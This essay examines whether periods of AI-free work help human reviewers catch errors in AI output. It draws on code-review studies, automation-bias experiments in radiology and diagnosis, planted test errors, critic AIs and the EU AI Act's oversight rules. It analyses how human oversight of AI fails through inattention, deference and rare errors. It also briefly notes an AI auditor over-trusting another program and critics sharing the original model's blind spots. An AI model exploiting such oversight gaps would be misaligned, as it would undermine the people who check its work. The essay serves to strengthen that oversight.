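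Shen and Tamkin measured how well people learned something new over about an hour. They didn't test whether engineers lose old skills, or ask anyone to review a pull request from a colleague or an AI. Evidence that experienced engineers are losing skills is mostly anecdotal. For example, an engineer with many years in the job told 404 Media that he had forgotten how to build a common kind of web interface (quoted in Futurism's *Software Engineers Say They're Losing the Ability to Code*).

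### What AI-free practice looks like

AI-free days are the most visible form of AI-free practice. On the website *No AI Fridays*, someone who posts as lazilyevaluated asks software teams to switch off their assistants once a week, write code by hand and read the documentation. Companies can sign up, but the site lists only htmx, a web-programming project. The site's author claims to have imposed the rule at htmx as "CEO", which may be a joke. *No AI Mondays* (Adamakis, 2025) describes a personal version by a senior engineer who worried that his skills would atrophy. Onarheim's *No Sloptober* (2026), a month-long challenge, bans even AI code review, which *No AI Fridays* allows. None of the three reports results.

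Other exercises target particular skills. *The New Reality of Coding in 2025* (Turkovic, 2025) sets out a four-week plan that begins with three days without AI, then a full week without it. During that week, engineers rebuild one module of a program by hand. They also practise debugging from logs and from stack traces (lists of the functions that were running when a program failed).

A reviewer can also predict what a change will do before reading the AI's explanation. Suppose an AI rewrites the code that retries failed payments. The reviewer reads the code and writes down, "If the bank takes the money but its reply gets lost, this charges the customer twice." She then reads in the AI's summary that retries are safe, and runs the code against a fake bank to check her prediction. This is an unaided first read, but she can often find out within minutes whether her judgement was correct, which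 a radiologist rarely can.

Atlassian, which makes software for teams, is the largest named company to describe an AI-free day. In its *AI Play/Pause Days*, a team uses AI as much as possible one day, avoids it the next, and then discusses the experience. About 120 people tried this. On the day without AI, over 80 per cent felt the urge to "just ask AI", and nearly a quarter used it without thinking. Afterwards, 92 per cent said they were more confident about when not to use AI. The exercise covers office work in general and aims to improve a team's habits, and Atlassian suggests repeating it monthly or quarterly. The results are all self-reported, and Atlassian reports no measure of participants' skill or the quality of their code.

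*Our most prolific engineers* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Amazon has told its engineers that not every task needs AI. Amazon's aim was to save on the cost of running the models, but the advice might also give engineers some unaided practice. No company seems to have announced that it tried AI-free days and gave them up, though companies seldom publicise such decisions.

Some engineers might use AI during AI-free practice anyway, judging by Shen and Tamkin's early pilot studies. In the first, 35 per cent of participants assigned to work without AI used it, and in the second about 25 per cent did so despite an explicit warning. The researchers solved this by switching to another recruitment platform and recording participants' screens. An employer could also record screens on AI-free days, but engineers would probably resent it.

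Managers would also need a way to tell whether the practice was working. In IT Brew's *How to prevent skill atrophy in the age of AI-assisted coding*, Ed Frederici, chief technology officer of the software company Appfire, suggests watching for a rise in a developer's defect rate or number of security incidents. But if AI writes most of that developer's code, these figures have the same weakness as revert rates. Managers would learn more from his other suggestion, that developers give an "oral defense" of why they accepted the AI's code, and they could arrange this without switching the AI off.

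### Does writing code make people better reviewers?

A reviewer has to work out what a change does and compare it with what it should do. Google engineer Addy Osmani argues in *Skill Atrophy* that reviewing AI-written code effectively requires a deep understanding of code, and that this understanding needs regular exercise. He and colleagues cite research in which the ability to evaluate, debug and check AI output was found mainly among experienced developers. That is consistent with Osmani's argument, but experienced developers have also reviewed more code and seen more systems fail, so the finding doesn't establish how much of their advantage comes from writing code.

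Shen and Tamkin's results only partly support the argument. People who worked without AI did much better at diagnosing errors, which a reviewer needs to do. But debugging usually starts from a known failure, such as a crash or an error message. A reviewer often sees code that runs without failing and has to suspect a problem before she can diagnose it. Reading code is closer to this task, and working without AI made the least difference there.

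Writing code by hand probably helps engineers most when the code belongs to the system they review. An engineer who rebuilds her company's refund module might discover that a refund sometimes arrives before the record of the payment. If an AI later deletes the check for that case to simplify the module, she will know why the check was there. A day of programming puzzles would not have taught her this. Her knowledge will go out of date as others change the module, and she will need to refresh it more often if AI triples the number of changes.

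However, knowledge doesn't help a reviewer who approves a change without reading it. In He and colleagues' study, the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the surge, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Some of these may have followed a careful read, but the pattern looks more like a shortage of time than of skill. An AI-free day would worsen that shortage if managers kept the same output targets.

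A weekly AI-free day would reduce a team's output by roughly 6 per cent. This is based on the main estimate from He and colleagues, that AI raised a developer's output of pull requests to 1.46 times its earlier level. At that rate, five days with AI produce as much as 7.3 days without it, while four days with AI and one without produce as much as 6.84. If the true figure is 2.09, the loss is about 10 per cent. Reviewers would also have slightly fewer changes to read. But the team could instead accept the same loss of output to free some hours for careful review, which would add human scrutiny immediately and let engineers practise reviewing.

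For an engineer new to a language or a system, writing some code by hand seems worth the time, since Shen and Tamkin's trial showed a loss in that situation. For an experienced reviewer, predicting what a change will do seems a better use of time, because it takes minutes, gives quick feedback and exercises the judgement that review requires. Both recommendations are inferences. Shen and Tamkin measured quiz marks, He and colleagues counted reverts and fixes, and Atlassian surveyed opinions, but none of them counted the defects that engineers found after a period of AI-free practice.

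A trial could test whether AI-free practice improves review by assigning some engineers to write code without AI for half a day each week, some to spend the same time on careful review, and some to work as usual. After six months, all of them would review the same AI-written changes under normal time pressure, and the researchers would count the real defects each group found and the false alarms it raised.

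### Tests, smaller changes and AI reviewers

Teams have other ways to reduce software faults, some of which would work even if reviewers were tired. An automated test runs the code and checks the result after every change. A test that simulates a lost reply from the bank would catch the double charge even if nobody thought about it that day. However, somebody has to think of the case first, and an AI that wrote both the payment code and its tests may have overlooked the lost reply in both. Adamakis says he can recognise misleading tests because he has written enough of them himself, so teams that rely on tests still need skilled people.

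Smaller changes are easier to follow, but AI seems to be making changes larger. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Splitting a 600-line pull request into ten helps a reviewer understand each part, but she might approve all ten without noticing that they don't fit together. It also adds nine pull requests to a queue that is already too long.

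The clearest advantage of AI reviewers is that they can read every change. He et al. note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate them. An AI reviewer may share the misunderstanding of the AI that wrote the code, especially if both run on the same model. Human review also spreads knowledge of the system around a team, a benefit that is lost if only software reads the code.

AI reviewers could also make practice at writing code by hand more useful. No AI Fridays recommends running them on code that people have written themselves, because people can learn from the feedback. An engineer could rebuild a module without help, have an AI review it, and then run the code to check the faults it reports. The AI would still miss some of her mistakes, but she would learn more than if nobody corrected her work.

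He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests can be merged without human review. A company could exempt wording corrections on a help page, for example, and require a written comment from a person on any change to code that moves money or controls access to customers' data. Engineers also have the most reason to practise writing that code by hand.

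## Does unaided work keep reviewers able to catch AI errors?

An engineer who writes payment code by hand should get better at recognising faults in it, but that is only one of three things a reviewer has to do to catch an AI's error. She has to examine the faulty part of the output closely, recognise that it is wrong, and then overrule the AI. The error gets through if she fails at any of these steps, so her chance of catching it is

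$$P(\text{catch}) = P(\text{examine}) \times P(\text{recognise}) \times P(\text{overrule})$$

where each chance assumes that she managed the step before. To take some illustrative figures, suppose a reviewer closely examines half of the AI's errors, recognises 80 per cent of those, and overrules the AI on 90 per cent of the ones she recognises.

| What improves | Calculation | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
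| Nothing | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 36% |
| Recognition rises to 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 41% |
| Recognition becomes perfect | 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.9 | 45% |
| Close examination rises to 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 58% |

Unaided practice most directly affects how well reviewers recognise errors they examine. This reviewer would miss more than half of the errors even if she recognised every one she examined, because she doesn't look closely at the rest. Practice would do more for someone who examines 90 per cent of errors but recognises only 40 per cent of those. That second reviewer catches 32 per cent of all errors, and raising her recognition to 60 per cent would bring that to 49 per cent.

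The steps also affect one another. Someone who knows the work well can examine it faster, and may be more willing to trust her own judgement over the software's. Unaided practice could therefore improve all three steps, but only experiments can show whether it does.

An AI can also mislead a reviewer by failing to point out a problem. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that separates errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the aid didn't flag. To avoid errors of omission, a reviewer has to check places where the AI gave her no reason to look.

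### Experienced readers still follow wrong suggestions

If skill were enough, experts would catch nearly all the errors they can recognise. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists of differing experience rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

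| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience clearly helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread most of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. All three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so a hospital looking only at those cases couldn't have told who would resist a wrong one. The experiment didn't test the radiologists without suggestions, so part of each group's difference in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions may reflect help from the right ones rather than harm from the wrong ones.

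*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared mammogram reading with and without a real commercial AI system. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and then read the same ones with the AI six weeks later. In 14 cases, the AI did not mark the cancer. The readers detected a median of 71 per cent of those cancers alone and 39 per cent with the AI.

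I think this is the strongest evidence that skill alone doesn't protect reviewers. The same people had found most of those cancers six weeks earlier. They presumably had plenty of unaided practice too, since British screening still relied on human readers. More likely, they looked less closely or became less willing to act on what they saw. An eye tracker recorded 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second on those cases, down from 0.47, but that 6 per cent fall seems too small to explain so many missed cancers. Readers may have looked at some cancers and dismissed them because the AI hadn't marked them.

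On 14 other mammograms, however, the AI had raised a false alarm, and there the readers did better with it, correctly clearing 39 per cent instead of 21. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman's mammogram that the AI had marked in three places. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without the AI, but only two did with it. The AI scored the three places 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers. Or they may have become less inclined to call women back between the first round and the second, which would also lower their detection of cancers. The study can't rule this out because everyone read without the AI first.

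Reviewers can also abandon a correct answer they reached unaided. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues, who secretly shifted 30 per cent of an AI's ratings by one category. Six breast radiologists followed the wrong rating in 36.1 per cent of altered cases when they saw it before deciding. When they gave their own rating first, they wrongly revised it towards the AI's in 33.9 per cent. The most experienced radiologists did so less often (28.3 per cent) than the least experienced (38.3 per cent). A one-category change is small, so the radiologists may have been unsure in some of these cases.

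Experience protected readers more fully in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, very experienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings, both with and without the AI. Inexperienced readers did the same in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Because the two groups did equally well unaided, an unaided test on these scans would not have shown which readers the AI would mislead. Perhaps the experienced readers trusted their own judgement more. However, the groups were tiny.

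Doctors who use chatbots can also be misled by AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Physicians offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3 per cent for their reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for those offered error-free recommendations. The trial had no group without AI, so some of that gap may again come from losing correct advice rather than from being misled.

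None of these experiments gave some reviewers extra unaided practice and then tested whether they caught more errors. Experienced people usually have more practice than beginners, but they are also more confident and have seen more unusual cases, so a hospital can't use their advantage to predict what a monthly session without AI would achieve.

### Rotating reviewers through unaided work

The most direct support for rotation still seems to be the 1996 flight simulation by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, in which people caught more of a computer's failures after doing its job themselves for ten minutes. The researchers measured how many errors people caught once the automation was back on, which is the relevant outcome. But a larger study did not replicate the benefit, and nobody has shown that it applies to reviewing an AI's written output.

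The benefit probably came from closer examination, the step that made the most difference in the example above. If so, short, frequent periods without the AI should work better than a full week once a quarter.

No organisation seems to have published a test of such a scheme for people who review AI output. As an example, suppose ten people check an AI that sorts reports of drug side effects into serious and not serious, and each handles 40 reports a day.

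1. Everyone, including senior staff, starts the day with four reports for which the software hides the AI's answer. They do the other 36 with the AI.
2. The software picks the four at random.
3. The AI still classifies those four in the background. At the end of the day, the software lists the reports on which the person and the AI disagreed.
4. A colleague decides who was right, without knowing which answer came from the AI, and the reviewer sees her mistakes.

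The figure of one report in ten is only a guess. Reviewers would get practice with feedback, and the AI would still check each report on the same day.

The scheme would also let the manager estimate how many AI errors reviewers miss. In ten weeks, the team would handle 2,000 reports unaided and 18,000 with the AI. If the AI turned out to be wrong on 50 of the 2,000, it probably made about 450 errors in the 18,000. If reviewers correctly overruled it 150 times, they would be catching about a third of its errors (between 26 and 46 per cent, allowing for chance in the count of 50). The true share would be lower, because errors that the person and the AI both made don't show up in the comparison. To find those errors, the colleague would have to check a sample of the reports on which the two agreed.

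Comparing how reviewers do with and without the AI's answer can also show which step is weak. If reviewers working alone correctly answer 80 per cent of the cases the AI gets wrong, but catch only a third of those errors when they see the AI's answer, they have the skill and aren't using it. More unaided work is unlikely to help them much, unless it also makes them more attentive.

### Why people miss rare errors

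People find a smaller share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the target prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher who studies visual search, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that the effect applies to screening, where only about 0.4 per cent of people have the disease. He said that even if an AI handled half of the cases, the share with the disease among the rest would rise only to about 0.8 per cent.

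Part of the reason may be that suspicions are seldom correct when errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer suspects 80 per cent of wrong outputs and 5 per cent of right ones.

| In 1,000 outputs | Wrong outputs she suspects | Right outputs she suspects | Suspicions that prove correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 are wrong | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 5 are wrong | 4 | about 50 | 7% |

In the second case, more than nine in ten of her suspicions turn out to be wrong. She will probably start to demand stronger evidence before she acts, or stop looking sooner, and either change will make her miss more of the few errors that remain.

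AI errors were very common in the experiments above. Dratsch and colleagues used wrong suggestions for 12 of 40 mammograms, and in the Pakistani trial one group received errors in half of its cases. Reviewers of a more reliable AI might well catch a smaller share of its errors than those experiments suggest, though there would be fewer errors to do harm. Pesapane's team warns against treating its own rates as estimates for real screening. Unaided sessions don't change how often the AI makes errors when the reviewer returns to aided work.

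### Planting errors for reviewers to find

Seeding errors into the material makes them less rare for reviewers. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to a 1964 remark by Broadbent about people who watch radar screens or inspect industrial goods. Airports now use a version called threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects something, and the software immediately shows whether it had added a fake.

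The best data on how well this works as a test are in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The software added a fake threat to 2.9 per cent of bags. Screeners' average hit rate rose over the four years and was below 90 per cent for the first two and a half. In covert tests, where people tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint, screeners caught 79 per cent.

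Screeners who did better on the planted fake images also did better in the covert tests, so the fakes do measure screening ability. But every screener in the study saw fakes, so the study can't show whether planting them made anyone more watchful. The hit rate may have risen because screeners got better at screening or because they learned to recognise images they had seen before.

Unrealistic fakes are another problem. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought about a third of projected images looked unrealistic. A screener may also assume a bag is safe once the software shows that it hasn't added a fake. A reviewer of AI-written memos could get good at finding clumsy planted mistakes and still miss the AI's own mistakes, which tend to be plausible.

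Measuring how well one person catches errors takes many planted errors. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 per screener were enough for a rough comparison, but that reaching the reliability they recommend for results with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, took 214 on average. If 3 per cent of the drug reviewer's 36 daily aided reports contained a planted error, she would see about one a day, so reaching 100 would take more than four months and reaching 214 about nine months.

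Researchers have also planted errors in a language model's judgements to test the people reviewing them. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience rate teaching videos alone, then showed them an AI's ratings, some of which they had changed by at least two points on a five-point scale. Shown a changed rating and a correct one, the raters would typically agree less with the changed one about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That is well short of reliable, even though the researchers had warned them that the AI could be wrong.

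The experiment also shows that planting usable errors takes work. The researchers changed 34 ratings but had to discard eight, for reasons such as experts disagreeing about the right rating or being unable to check it from the video. An employer would also need a dependable way to remove a planted error before it reached a client if the reviewer missed it.

### First judgements and smaller workloads

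*Trusting the Tool* cites research in which making an unaided first judgement reduced over-reliance on AI. In Pesapane's experiment, however, the difference was small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

Requiring a first judgement may therefore not be enough unless what happens afterwards also changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. Much software lets a reviewer accept an answer with one click but prompts her for a written reason if she rejects it. An employer could reverse this when a reviewer wants to abandon her first judgement, by requiring her to write down what she missed that the AI's answer included.

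Limits on volume give people more time or energy for each item. The European Union lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a stretch, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* says that little is known about how performance changes over time. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss security research centre CASRA, cites a study in which the hit rate fell by 2 per cent after ten minutes when the workload was high, and then fell faster.

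| Measure | Step it mainly helps | Evidence that people catch more errors | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Recognition, perhaps examination | The 1996 simulation, which a later study failed to replicate | Any gain in attention may fade within the hour |
| Seeded errors | Examination | Good evidence that they measure skill, little that they improve it | People may learn to spot the fakes |
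| Unaided first judgement | Examination and recognition | Mixed | People can still give up a right answer |
| Limits on volume | Examination | Indirect, from screeners who tire | Needs more staff or leaves some output unreviewed |

Limiting volume looks like the best first step for a team with too much to read, like the code reviewers in He and colleagues' study. Rotation makes more sense where people have enough time but their unaided results are poor. Teams can add seeded errors to either approach, mainly to check whether it is working.

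### When the reviewer couldn't have found the answer herself

All this assumes that the reviewer could recognise the error if she looked hard enough. Unaided practice can't supply knowledge she never had. A family doctor who has never heard of a rare blood disease won't learn to diagnose it by working without AI every Friday.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested physicians on this kind of problem. They made a diagnosis, saw a language model's answer, and tried again. When the model's answer was misleading, their second attempts were often no better than their first, and sometimes worse. Showing them the model's reasoning didn't help. Physicians also tended to rate the misleading answers lower, which suggests that some of them sensed a problem but couldn't work out the right diagnosis. (The estimates are very imprecise.)

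People also tend to defer more when an AI's output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. One response is to ask the AI for something easier to verify. A reviewer who couldn't have written a legal memo can still open each case it cites and check that the quoted passage is there. This will catch invented quotations, but she needs a specialist to catch a misreading of the law.

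Another response is to have a second AI criticise the first. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports the closest test. In it, 72 physicians diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on benchmark tests, along with a traffic light for each case based on the average rating from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

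The result is promising, but the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. The light also showed physicians only where to be suspicious. A written critique could explain what is wrong, which could help people recognise errors they would never have found, but a convincing false objection could also lead them to abandon a right answer.

A critic can also make people less careful with whatever it doesn't flag, much as the British mammogram readers missed more of the cancers that the AI hadn't marked. For example, the reviewer who examines half of all errors closely and catches 36 per cent might, with a critic, examine 90 per cent of the errors it flags but only 30 per cent of the rest.

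- If the critic flags 80 per cent of errors, she examines 78 per cent overall and catches 56 per cent.
- If it flags only 20 per cent, she examines 42 per cent and catches 30 per cent, which is worse than having no critic.

On these figures, the critic is useful only if it flags more than a third of errors. A critic could flag fewer if it shares the original AI's misunderstandings, as one built on the same model might. *Trusting the Tool* investigates a related danger, that an AI auditing code may rely too much on another program's assurances. An employer could test a critic on the planted errors and on the AI errors that unaided reviewers had found.

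### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act has rules on human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 14 requires the companies that supply these systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard it or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in it.

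These duties cover all three steps of catching an error. Awareness of automation bias should encourage people to examine the output closely, competence is necessary to recognize an error, and authority lets people overrule the system. But neither article requires anyone to work without the AI. At most, Article 26 implies this by requiring competence, and an employer could claim that qualified staff and training on the software are enough. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had medical degrees and AI training, and errors in the recommendations still lowered their scores.

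The Act comes closest to requiring independent judgement in its rules on identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The rule doesn't require either of them to decide before seeing the system's answer, so both could defer to the same wrong match.

The EU has postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. An employer that starts rotating reviewers through unaided work now could have a year or more of results before the duties apply, which would be better evidence of the reviewers' competence than a training certificate.
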